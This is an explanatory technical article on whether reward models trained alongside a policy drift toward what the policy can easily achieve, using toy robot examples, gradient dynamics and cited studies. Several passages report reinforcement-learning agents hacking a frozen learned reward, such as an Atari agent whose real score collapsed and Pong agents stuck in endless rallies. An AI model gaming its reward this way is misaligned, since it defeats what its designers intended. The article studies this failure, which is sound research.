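# Reward models trained together with the policy, and whether their targets drift toward what the policy can achieve

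## Background: policies, rewards, returns and what it means to learn them together

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, a game player or a language model, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for what happened, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. In the simplest case, a designer writes the scoring rule before training starts and doesn't change it. In other systems, the scoring rule is itself a neural network, trained during the same run as the agent. The agent's target then changes during training, and it may shift toward results the agent can already produce easily.

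### Reward, return and value

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Most policies are probabilistic. In a state $s$, such a policy gives each available action $a$ a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ denotes the parameters of a neural network. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, although many implementations treat a whole answer as one action.

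Suppose a household robot begins every episode (one run from start to finish) in a room with a dusty floor and a stopped clock, and has time to sweep the floor or repair the clock, but not both. Sweeping takes one step and succeeds 90% of the time, while repairing the clock takes three steps and succeeds 20% of the time. The reward is the number a step or an outcome earns, here 2 for a clean floor, 10 for a working clock and 0 for anything else.

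Training aims at the return, which adds up the rewards of an episode. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the key concepts of the field, gives two common versions. One is the plain sum over a fixed number of steps. The other multiplies each reward by a power of a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions in the episode, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Discounting makes earlier rewards count more than later ones and keeps an endless sum finite. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and steps numbered from zero, a clean floor yields a return of 2, while a working clock earns a reward of 10 at step 2, for a return of $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$.

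The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy. The action-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterward. For the robot, the action-value of sweeping is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ and that of repairing is $0.2 \times 8.1 = 1.62$, so sweeping is better even though a working clock earns five times the reward. Without the discount, repairing is better, at 2.0 against 1.8. Repairing is also better with the discount if practice raises the robot's success rate at repairs to 50%, which raises the action-value of repairing to 4.05.

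None of these changes altered the rewards. A value depends on what the policy can do, but a fixed reward does not. A robot may settle for sweeping because it is bad at clocks, so its sweeping is not evidence that its reward has changed.

Nobody can compute values exactly outside toy cases. Many systems therefore train a second network, called the value function or critic, to estimate them from experience. They often use temporal-difference learning, which computes the critic's training targets partly from the critic's own current estimates.

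The advantage of an action is its action-value minus the value of the state, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. A robot that picks each task half the time has $V = 1.71$, so the advantage is $+0.09$ for sweeping and $-0.09$ for repairing.

### The policy gradient

A large family of methods improves the policy with one formula, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training of language models, writes in this general shape:

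$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The right-hand factor, the gradient, is the direction to move the parameters to make the action just taken more likely. The left-hand factor, $\Psi_t$, measures how good the action turned out to be. The update makes the action more likely if $\Psi_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. $\Psi_t$ can be the raw return, the return minus a baseline such as the value of the state, or an estimate of the advantage. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the chosen action makes single updates less noisy without changing the average update.

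If the robot tries to repair the clock and succeeds, the return is 8.1 and the baseline is 1.71, so the update pushes hard toward repairing, with $\Psi = 6.39$. The attempt fails four times in five, and then the update pushes away from repairing, with $\Psi = -1.71$. The average push is $0.2 \times 6.39 - 0.8 \times 1.71 = -0.09$, which is the advantage again, so the robot gradually comes to choose the broom more often.

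The update also depends on how often the policy takes each action. When a single parameter controls a choice between two actions through a logistic curve, the average gradient equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the two action-values, where $p$ is the probability of the first action. The multiplier falls from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to about 0.01 at $p = 0.01$. Even under a fixed reward, a policy that has nearly stopped repairing clocks will therefore be slow to start again once repairing has become the better choice.

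### Fitting a reward to human comparisons

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. Christiano and colleagues instead showed people two short clips of the agent's behaviour, asked which they preferred, and trained a network to predict the answers. This network is the reward model, and its output replaces the reward from the environment.

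The link between scores and preferences comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If two items have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the model gives the probability that a judge prefers the first as

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Christiano and colleagues compared this model of preferences to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. Fitting the reward model means choosing parameters $\phi$ that make the answers people gave as probable as possible. For one comparison, in which a person chose item $c$ and rejected item $r$, the loss to minimise is $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$.

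Suppose the reward model scores a clip of a swept floor at 2.0 and a clip of a repaired clock at 1.0, and a person prefers the clock. The model gave that preference a probability of $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$, so the loss is $-\ln 0.27$, or 1.31. A gradient step raises the clock's score and lowers the floor's, each in proportion to 0.73, the probability the model gave the wrong answer. If the scores could be adjusted independently and the step size were 1, the clock would rise to 1.73 and the floor would fall to 1.27. The predicted probability of the person's answer would then be 0.61 and the loss 0.49. If people prefer the clock nine times in ten, repeated steps settle at a gap of $\ln 9$, about 2.2, because $\sigma(2.2) = 0.9$.

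Only the difference between two scores has meaning because, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero before giving them to the agent. The data determine the difference in scores only between things that people have compared, directly or through a chain of other comparisons. For everything else, the score is whatever the network happens to extrapolate.

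### Serial and joint training

Most language-model work fits the reward first and trains the policy afterwards. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out this serial procedure as the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The first stage collects comparisons and fits $\phi$. The second freezes the reward model and trains the policy to maximise

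$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\, r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, and the second term a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model. The best possible policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$. The starting model's habits therefore carry through. If it writes one kind of answer one time in ten and another kind nine times in ten, a reward gap of 2.2 in favour of the rarer kind only brings the two level when $\beta = 1$. That is a pull toward what the model already does, but it comes from the penalty. The reward itself stays where the first stage left it.

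Freezing the reward model causes problems because it was trained on outputs of an early policy, and further training moves the policy toward outputs missing from that data. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, reproduces a demonstration by Ibarz and colleagues, who froze a fully trained reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The return according to the reward model kept rising while the real game score collapsed. Christiano and colleagues had found a milder case in Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence. Both teams concluded that feedback has to continue while the agent learns.

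Joint training does this. In the system that Christiano and colleagues built, three processes ran side by side. The policy acted and learned from the current reward model; people compared pairs of clips drawn from that behaviour; and the reward model refitted itself to all the comparisons so far. In outline, the two networks take turns:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\, r_\phi(y), \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\, \nabla_\phi\, L(\phi; D)$$

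Here $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are step sizes, $L$ is the comparison loss, and $D$ is a growing set of comparisons between the policy's outputs. The serial procedure is the special case in which $\eta$ drops to zero before the first update of $\theta$.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, the joint version with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Its designers chose policy-gradient methods partly because these tolerate a reward that changes during training. Language-model researchers have since taken up the same idea. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that refits the reward model at intervals as the policy changes. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) describes one that alternates two policy updates with one reward model update.

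### The loop

In joint training, the reward model's scores train the policy, the policy generates the outputs that people compare, and their comparisons in turn train the reward model.

The standard description of this circle comes from Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They warned that a reward model trained only on old data is likely to generalise badly, while one trained on fresh samples from the policy is prone to "auto-induced distributional shift", in which the system alters the distribution of its own training data. Features that the reward model overrates become more common in the feedback data and features that it underrates disappear from it, so errors can build up. Feedback can't easily correct these errors once the policy has stopped producing varied alternatives.

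Casper and colleagues also noted that language-model developers mostly ran the steps one after another and gathered new preference labels after a certain number of policy updates. Collecting labels too often wastes information in the existing ones, and collecting them too rarely lets the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable. They classed both difficulties as tractable, meaning that better methods within the same framework could address them.

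If the reward model starts out underrating clock repair, it steers the household robot's policy away from the comparisons that would correct the mistake. When the robot repairs clocks in a fraction $p$ of episodes and sweeps floors in the rest, two clips drawn at random from its recent behaviour show one task of each kind with probability $2p(1-p)$. Out of 700 such pairs, about 350 compare clock repair with sweeping when $p = 0.5$, but only about 14 do when $p = 0.01$. The other 686 or so show the same task twice, nearly always sweeping, and carry almost no information about the difference in value between the tasks. The 2017 design reduces this effect by refitting the reward model to old comparisons as well as new ones, and by sending people the pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree most. However, it can still only choose among clips that the policy has produced.

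In the survey's account, these errors have no particular direction, so a reward model could overrate a difficult result as easily as an easy one. But the policy can fill the data with an overrated result only if it can produce that result, so the loop also depends on how easy results are to produce. Christiano and colleagues reported a related effect that was beneficial. With 1,400 comparisons, their agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. They suggested this might be because the learned reward also credits behaviour that high reward typically follows. If so, the credit depends on which policy is acting. A clumsy robot that picks up a screwdriver rarely goes on to produce a working clock, so a reward model trained on clips of that robot would give picking up the screwdriver little credit.

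Human judgement counteracts this, because the people who compare the clips still prefer the clock nine times in ten, however the robot spends its day. Some systems without human judges take their training signal from a critic's own estimates, from a second network that learns to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's, or from the answer that a language model gives most often.

The question is whether a target trained in this loop moves toward what the policy can already do. In the robot example, the reward model's gap between clock and floor should be 2.2, and it may stay there or shrink as the robot gives up on clocks.

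## What counts as drift, and which training signals produce it

Suppose that after a month of joint training, the gap between clock and floor in the household robot's reward model has fallen from 2.2 to 0.8. If people's preferences have changed to match, the reward model is working as intended. Otherwise, something else has moved the target, and the robot's own habits are a likely cause. We can't tell which happened by watching the robot, since it might sweep all day under either reward.

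### The snapshot test

In this discussion, a reward model drifts toward the achievable if its scores rise, relative to an outside standard, most for the outcomes that the current policy reaches most often. This is a working definition, not a standard one in the field. Testing for drift requires a set of outcomes fixed before training and copies of the reward model saved at intervals, called snapshots. Each snapshot scores the whole set, and those scores are compared with scores from the outside standard, such as fresh human comparisons or an answer key. The test also requires a record of how often the current policy reaches each outcome.

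For outcome $i$, let $r_k(i)$ be the score from snapshot $k$ and $s(i)$ the score from the standard. The excess is

$$e_k(i) = r_k(i) - s(i)$$

The test compares the change in excess from one snapshot to the next with the frequency $f_k(i)$ at which the policy reaches the outcome. A positive relation indicates drift, as long as the excess moves away from zero. A rise from $-0.5$ to 0 is a correction, because the reward model had been underrating that outcome.

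Preference data fix only the differences between scores, so the scores need centring before anyone compares them. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) points out that, for a language model, the arbitrary constant this leaves can differ from prompt to prompt. The paper removes it by requiring the average reward to be zero under a fixed distribution of answers. For snapshots, it is enough to subtract each prompt's mean score over the fixed set, and to do the same with the standard.

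In the robot's case, the centred standard is $+1.1$ for the clock and $-1.1$ for the floor. An early snapshot of the reward model matches it. A month later, the scores are $+0.4$ and $-0.4$, and the robot sweeps in 95% of episodes. This is drift toward the achievable, because the excess has risen by 0.7 for the floor, which the robot almost always reaches, and fallen by 0.7 for the clock, which it hardly ever reaches. The reward model now predicts that a person will choose the clock 69% of the time, while people still choose it 90% of the time.

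Developers more often evaluate a reward model indirectly, by training a policy on it and judging what the policy produces. Casper and colleagues note that the result depends on the learning algorithm, network and computing budget used for the policy. They also note that human approval serves as both the training signal and the test, so the same human errors tend to affect both. Testing the reward model on a fixed set of outcomes avoids the dependence on policy training, but it doesn't help with the shared errors unless better-informed judges set the standard.

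Some projects have run something close to this test. In *J-Zero* (2026), a judge adapts along with the model whose answers it scores. The paper tests the judge from every iteration on RM-Bench, a fixed benchmark for reward models. Average accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.95%, with the largest gains on the hardest comparisons. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) similarly checks a judge's agreement with people on a fixed set of conversations. The J-Zero result is evidence against a large loss of accuracy in that system. But a benchmark average doesn't separate the kinds of answers the current policy writes often from those it writes rarely, so it could hide a modest bias toward the policy's usual answers.

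### Four things that resemble drift

A policy can settle on an easy task even when its reward never changes. The robot that preferred its broom because it was bad at clocks is an example, since every snapshot of its reward would give the same scores. The word "drift" can also refer to changes in the policy. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained a coding model with about 3 billion parameters to write, compare and repair programs, using one small set of added weights for all three tasks. By the fifth iteration, its KL divergence from its starting point was 0.0822, about 34 times that of a model trained only to write programs (0.0024). It also solved fewer problems in HumanEval, a benchmark outside its training data (77.1% per attempt against 79.6%). Batjargal and Tomuro accurately call this policy drift, since unit tests supplied the reward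 throughout and the target stayed fixed. Each condition had only one run, so the difference in KL divergence is more convincing than the difference in solved problems.

New labels can also raise the score of a familiar outcome because people like it more than the reward model had predicted. This moves the target toward the standard. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports simulations in which a "gold-standard" reward model stood in for human judgement while researchers repeatedly retrained a learned reward model. Overoptimisation, in which a policy gains on the learned reward but not on the real one, shrank from round to round, with improvements levelling off after three rounds. If people's preferences change during training, the standard has to change too, and each snapshot of the reward model has to be compared with labels from the same date. Otherwise a reward model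 that has accurately tracked its users' preferences would appear to have drifted.

A third possibility is that the reward model was always wrong about things the policy rarely does. Casper and colleagues note that many different reward functions can fit the same feedback, even with unlimited data, and that a network may base its scores on incidental features of the examples. If the score for a working clock is 1.5 too low in both the first and last snapshots, the robot has a serious problem, but the reward model hasn't drifted.

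The fourth is the hacking of a frozen reward model. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. Their example is a robot whose owner wants three rooms cleaned and values them equally, but whose reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both the robot's reward and the owner's. Cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen earns 0 under the robot's reward and 2 under the owner's. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the robot's reward and lowers the owner's. Skalse and colleagues also proved that, when every probabilistic policy is available, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

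A policy can hack a reward model that never changes, so snapshots of a hacked reward model are identical. Hacking and drift therefore need different remedies. Retraining can fix a frozen reward model that a policy has learned to exploit, as *Cooper* (2025) found with a reward model updated alongside a language model, but drift happens only because the reward model is being retrained.

### Two outcomes and two parameters

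A very small example is enough to show drift arising from the mathematics alone. The policy has one parameter, $p$, the probability that it aims at an easy outcome, which it reaches with probability 0.9. Otherwise it aims at a hard outcome, which it reaches with probability 0.1. The reward also has one parameter, $w$. It gives $w$ for the easy outcome and $1-w$ for the hard one. The expected return is

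$$J(p,w) = 0.9\,p\,w + 0.1\,(1-p)(1-w)$$

The policy improves by following the slope of $J$ in $p$:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 0.9w - 0.1(1-w) = w - 0.1$$

So the policy should move toward the easy outcome when $w$ is above 0.1 and toward the hard one when $w$ is below 0.1. At $w=0.1$, the reward for the hard outcome is nine times the reward for the easy one, which exactly offsets its being nine times less likely.

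Now let the reward's parameter follow the slope of the same $J$. A programmer could bring this about by letting the gradient of the return flow into the parameters of the reward as well as those of the policy. The slope in $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w} = 0.9p - 0.1(1-p) = p - 0.1$$

The middle expression is how often the policy reaches the easy outcome minus how often it reaches the hard one. The reward therefore shifts weight toward whichever outcome the policy currently reaches more often, and the snapshot test measures this shift.

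If both parameters climb at the same rate, the system obeys

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = w - 0.1, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = p - 0.1$$

Both rates are zero at $p = w = 0.1$. To see what happens elsewhere, let $S = p + w - 0.2$ and $D = p - w$. Adding the two equations gives $dS/dt = S$, and subtracting them gives $dD/dt = -D$, so

$$S(t) = S_0\,e^{t}, \qquad D(t) = D_0\,e^{-t}$$

The difference between the parameters shrinks toward zero, while any gap between their sum and 0.2 grows exponentially. The point $(0.1, 0.1)$ is therefore a saddle, reached only from starts exactly on the line $p + w = 0.2$. From any start above the line, the two parameters eventually rise together until each reaches 1. The policy then always aims at the easy outcome, and the reward gives nothing for the hard one. Any start below the line leads to $p = w = 0$, where the policy always aims at the hard outcome. The region below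 the line is a right triangle with two sides of 0.2 and an area of 0.02, so the other 98% of the unit square leads to the easy outcome.

The table shows one run. The policy starts evenly split, at $p = 0.5$, and the reward starts at $w = 0.05$, which makes the hard outcome worth 19 times as much as the easy one.

| Time | $p$ | $w$ | Return by the current reward | Return by the original reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
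| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.155 | 0.069 |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.309 | 0.062 |
| 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.703 | 0.048 |
| 1.7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.045 |

At first the policy moves slightly toward the hard outcome, which the original reward favors. But it still reaches the easy outcome nine times as often as the hard one, so $w$ rises above 0.1 almost immediately and the policy starts moving toward the easy outcome instead. By the end of training, the logged return has risen nearly thirteenfold, while the return measured with the original reward has fallen by a third.

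The 98% figure overstates how much joint training changes the policy's behaviour. With $w$ frozen, every start with $w$ above 0.1 also sends the policy to the easy outcome, and those starts make up 90% of the square. Joint ascent diverts another 8.5% of starts from the hard outcome to the easy one, and 0.5% the other way. However, it changes the reward itself for almost every start. A reward that began at $w = 0.2$, and so valued the hard outcome four times as highly as the easy one, ends up giving the hard outcome no value. If someone later improved the robot's skill at the hard task, the robot would get no reward for doing it.

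The split becomes more lopsided as the difference in difficulty grows. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the saddle moves to $(0.4, 0.4)$ and 68% of starts end at the easier outcome. With equal rates, the dividing line cuts the square in half, and the starting values alone determine which outcome wins. In the small triangle in the original example, at $p = 0.05$ and $w = 0.12$, a fixed reward would send the policy to the easy outcome, but the policy currently reaches the hard outcome about twice as often, so joint ascent ends at the hard one. Joint ascent pulls the policy toward what it already does, and ease matters because it makes an outcome more frequent.

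The outcome also depends on how fast the reward learns relative to the policy. If the reward learns a hundred times more slowly, the run in the table ends at the hard outcome, because the policy moves away from the easy one before $w$ can reach 0.1. Slowing the reward further doesn't change the outcome for most of the square, for the reason already given. The dividing line is straight in this simple version of the example, where the parameters are themselves the weights. With logistic parameters, the line bends but the saddle stays in the same place.

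The equations are a case of the game analyzed in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013), in which two players with two actions each adjust their probabilities by gradient ascent on their own expected payoff. When the players share one payoff, as the policy and the reward do here, and the dynamics have a saddle point, they end up at a Nash equilibrium on the edge of the square of possible probabilities, where neither can gain by changing alone. Both corners in the example are equilibria of this kind. $J$ is 0.9 at the easy corner and 0.1 at the hard one, so the joint optimum is the easy corner, where the reward has come to favor what the policy does well.

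### Changing what trains the reward

Everything so far follows from updating $w$ to increase $J$. We call this cooperative training because the reward and the policy are trained to increase the same quantity. Other ways of updating $w$ lead the same policy to different outcomes.

The simplest case is to keep $w$ fixed. At $w = 0.05$, the policy has a constant slope of $-0.05$, so if it starts at $p = 0.5$, it stops producing the easy outcome after 10 units of time. The expected return rises from 0.07 to 0.095. At $w = 0.2$, the policy produces only the easy outcome after 5 units of time. This is correct, because the easy outcome then yields 0.18 on average and the hard one 0.08. Someone who saw only the policy could not tell this second run from the drifting one.

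#### Predicting outside labels

Most reward models learn by reducing their error on labels. Call this predictive training. Suppose the reward model is a table with one entry per outcome, and that a person labels each outcome the policy reaches, with 0.05 for the easy one and 0.95 for the hard one. Each label moves the matching entry a fraction of the way toward the correct value. On average, the entries change as

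$$\frac{dr_E}{dt} = 0.9p\,(0.05 - r_E), \qquad \frac{dr_H}{dt} = 0.1(1-p)\,(0.95 - r_H)$$

The policy affects how fast each entry moves but not its target. If each label removes a tenth of the remaining error, halving the error takes about 6.6 labels. At $p = 0.5$, the hard outcome occurs in one episode in 20, so halving its error takes about 130 episodes. At $p = 0.99$, it takes about 6,600. Learning about rare outcomes is therefore slow, but this isn't drift under the snapshot test because no entry moves away from its label.

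Slow learning can still leave the policy stuck. Suppose the table starts with 0.05 for the easy outcome, which is correct, and 0.3 for the hard one, which is too low. Aiming at the easy outcome is then worth $0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.045$, and aiming at the hard one is worth $0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$. The policy shifts toward the easy outcome, labels for the hard one become scarce, and its entry may stay near 0.3 permanently. If that entry had been too high, the policy would have aimed at the hard outcome, and the resulting labels would have corrected the error.

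Control theorists worked out this asymmetry decades ago for agents that learn how their surroundings respond to them. Hung, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, give the argument in one line. Let $\theta_*$ be the true parameters, $\check\theta$ the ones an agent settles on by fitting its own data, and $J(\pi,\theta)$ the average reward of policy $\pi$ if $\theta$ were true. Let $\check\pi$ be the best policy for $\check\theta$, and $J(\theta)$ the best reward available under $\theta$. Then

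$$J(\check\theta) = J(\check\pi, \check\theta) = J(\check\pi, \theta_*) \le J(\theta_*)$$

The middle equality holds because, in the long run, the data correct every mistake about what $\check\pi$ does. The inequality holds because $\check\pi$ may not be the best policy in reality. An agent that only fits its own data can therefore end up too pessimistic about what is possible, but not too optimistic. In the table above, it ends up with 0.045 when 0.095 was available.

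This refines Casper and colleagues' account, in which errors have no direction. The errors may begin at random, but those that persist tend to be underestimates of things the policy has stopped trying. The result resembles drift toward what the policy can achieve, even though the target never changed.

#### When outcomes share parameters

A neural network uses shared parameters to score different outcomes, so a label on outcome $i$ also moves the score of outcome $j$, in proportion to the overlap between the gradients of the two scores. Most labels come from common outcomes. At $p = 0.99$, the policy reaches the easy outcome 891 times for every time it reaches the hard one. With an overlap of just 1% and errors of equal size on the two outcomes, the easy labels would have about nine times as much influence on the hard outcome's score as its own labels. The network still ends up at the right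 scores if it can fit every label and the rare labels keep coming, but until then the rare outcome's score may rise or fall because of labels on other outcomes.

A network that can't fit every label has a more lasting problem, because the best available compromise depends on how often each label appears. Take a reward model with a single adjustable number $\theta$, which scores the easy outcome $\theta$ and the hard one $2\theta$. It can't match labels of 0.05 and 0.95. Minimising the squared error, weighted by how often the policy reaches each outcome, gives

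$$\theta = \frac{0.05\,f_E + 1.9\,f_H}{f_E + 4f_H}$$

where $f_E = 0.9p$ and $f_H = 0.1(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$, this puts $\theta$ at 0.18 and the gap in favour of the hard outcome also at 0.18. At $p = 1$, both are 0.05. Nobody has changed a label, yet the gap has shrunk by almost three quarters because the policy moved. After centring, the excess has risen for the frequent outcome and fallen for the rare one, so the snapshot test counts this as drift. It is also self-confirming, since a policy trained on this reward prefers the easy outcome at every positive $\theta$. Outside labels therefore rule out drift in a table, but a shared network also needs enough flexibility or enough labels on rare outcomes.

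Sharing parameters does the most damage when the labels themselves come from the policy. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, analysed language models that are rewarded for agreeing with their own most common answer. When each problem has its own parameters, the model becomes more confident in the answer it already favours for that problem. A parameter shared by all problems, such as a general leaning toward one answer, receives the training signal from every problem at once and can push them all to the same answer. In experiments with a small Transformer, the kind of network behind language models, this collapse disappeared when Ding altered the output to prevent any shared leaning, and returned when the leaning was restored. Sharing parameters is not harmful in itself, because Ding also identifies a protective kind in which growing confidence on one problem carries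 over to others.

In the two-outcome example, the result depends heavily on where the labels come from. Suppose that instead of following a person's judgement, $w$ follows the share of the policy's successes that were easy ones. This is still prediction and can be perfectly accurate, but at $p = 0.5$ the share is 0.9, far above the threshold of 0.1. If $w$ keeps up with the policy, every run that starts with $p$ above about 0.012 ends at the easy outcome.

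#### Working against the policy

In adversarial training, the reward's parameter descends $J$ while the policy climbs it. The first equation stays the same and the second changes sign:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = w - 0.1, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = 0.1 - p$$

Whenever the policy reaches the easy outcome more often than the hard one, the reward for the easy outcome falls. Trajectories now circle the point that was a saddle. From $p = 0.5$ and $w = 0.05$, the reward for the easy outcome drops to zero almost immediately. Then $p$ falls to 0.1, after which both parameters circle the point $(0.1, 0.1)$ indefinitely, each moving between 0 and 0.2. Singh and colleagues proved that this happens generally for opposed payoffs when the centre lies inside the square. The players may never settle, but their average payoffs approach those of an equilibrium, which here is a return of 0.09.

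When a reward model is trained against the policy, its target moves away from current behaviour. This keeps the target from settling on what the policy can easily do, but gives the policy nothing stable to learn. The target doesn't necessarily move toward what anyone wants, because the equations include no outside judgement. Discriminators in imitation learning are also trained against the policy, but with an expert's behaviour as the outside signal, while those in skill discovery are trained cooperatively with the policy.

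#### Mixing the signals

Real systems can combine these signals, and then their relative strength decides the result. Suppose $w$ climbs $J$ but a fixed set of human labels also pulls it back toward 0.05, with strength $\lambda$:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = (p - 0.1) - \lambda\,(w - 0.05)$$

If the policy always aims at the easy outcome, $w$ settles at $0.05 + 0.9/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 9$, this is 0.15, which is above the threshold of 0.1, so the policy keeps aiming at the easy outcome. If $\lambda$ exceeds 18, $w$ falls below 0.1 whatever the policy does, so every starting point leads to the hard outcome. A weaker anchor slows the drift but still allows lock-in.

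A cooperative term can even be useful when the anchor is strong enough. According to Hung and colleagues, Kumar and Becker proposed one in 1982 to correct the pessimism of agents that fit only their own data. They added a multiple of $J(\theta)$ to the measure of fit, which tilts the estimate toward parameters under which high reward is possible, and the agent then tests those parameters by acting on them. The weight on this term has to grow without limit, so that the tilt is strong enough to prompt exploration, but more slowly than the amount of data, so that the evidence eventually outweighs it. Unlike in the two-outcome example, $J(\theta)$ here is the return of the best policy for those parameters, not of the current one. If $w$ started at 0.05 and were adjusted to increase the best achievable return, it would move toward 0, because the best policy at 0.05 aims at the hard outcome.

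*Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) brought the idea to deep reinforcement learning. Its agents learn a model of how the environment responds to actions, then train the policy inside that model. An added loss uses the current policy's imagined experience to push the model's predictions toward high-reward events, while training on real data limits how far those predictions can shift. On a benchmark of Atari games with limited practice, the average score rose from 97% to 153% of the human level. The games themselves supplied the score, so the gain can't come from an easier target. But the added loss changes predictions that can be tested against real play, whereas a learned reward has no comparable check unless new labels keep arriving.

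Mei and colleagues apply the same term to rewards learned from human comparisons, and in their version the direction is literally a choice of sign. They fit the reward by minimising

$$\ell(r, D) - \mathrm{sign}\cdot\alpha\, J^\star(r)$$

where $\ell$ is the error on the comparisons $D$, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added term, and $J^\star(r)$ is the best return available under reward $r$, less a penalty for leaving the starting model. When new comparisons keep coming in, they set the sign to $+1$, and the reward leans toward answers that might turn out to be good. When the data are fixed, nobody will ever check such a guess, so they set it to $-1$ and the reward leans against the answers that a policy would be most tempted to exploit. Whether a trained reward moves toward the policy, away from it or toward an outside standard thus depends on whose loss it descends: the policy's, an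 opponent's or the error on outside labels.

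## Temporal-difference learning: targets that depend on the current policy

Even when the reward isn't trained, most reinforcement-learning systems have a training target that changes with the policy. It comes from the critic, which usually learns by temporal-difference learning, a method for which Sutton gave the first formal results in 1988. Temporal-difference learning uses the difference between successive predictions, rather than the difference between a prediction and the final outcome, as conventional methods do.

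### How a late reward becomes early credit

When the agent moves from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ and receives reward $r_t$, the temporal-difference error is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The first two terms, the reward just received and the critic's discounted estimate of later rewards, form the bootstrapped target. The update moves $V(s_t)$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward this target, a change of $\alpha\,\delta_t$.

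Suppose the household robot repairs a clock by opening the case, freeing a gear and refitting the hands, and the reward of 10 comes only after the last step. Assume that the repair always succeeds, that there is no discount, that every estimate starts at zero and that $\alpha = 0.5$.

| After episode | Case closed | Case open | Gear freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
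| 3 | 1.25 | 5 | 8.75 |

The estimate spreads back by one state per episode, and all three values eventually approach 10.

The policy can use $\delta_t$ as the factor $\Psi_t$ in its update. If repairs sometimes fail, the critic might value an open case at 2 and a freed gear at 6. Freeing the gear then produces an error of $0 + 6 - 2 = 4$, and the policy becomes more likely to free it again, although the reward only comes one step later. If the critic's values are exact, the average error after an action equals the advantage of that action.

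Without a discount, the errors in an episode add up to the return minus the value of the starting state, because the values in between cancel. A repair that starts at a value of 2 therefore has errors totalling $+8$ if it succeeds and $-2$ if it fails. The critic only affects how the total is split between steps. A bad critic can still mislead a policy that learns from each step's error separately, since an inflated estimate for the next state makes the action leading there look good.

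Bootstrapping is worth this risk because it lets the critic reuse what it has learned elsewhere. Suppose the critic is trained on eight episodes. One passed through state A and then state B and received no reward. The other seven started in B, and six of them received a reward of 1. If the critic used only complete returns, it would value A at 0. Temporal-difference learning values B at 0.75, since six of the eight visits to B led to a reward of 1, and gives A the same value because A led straight to B. If the expected reward from B doesn't depend on how the agent got there, 0.75 is the better forecast for A.

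### A critic measures the present policy

A critic's target depends on the agent's behaviour (McGill University lecture slides, 2022). An on-policy critic learns from the actions that the current policy takes, so it estimates the reward that policy will collect, taking its mistakes into account.

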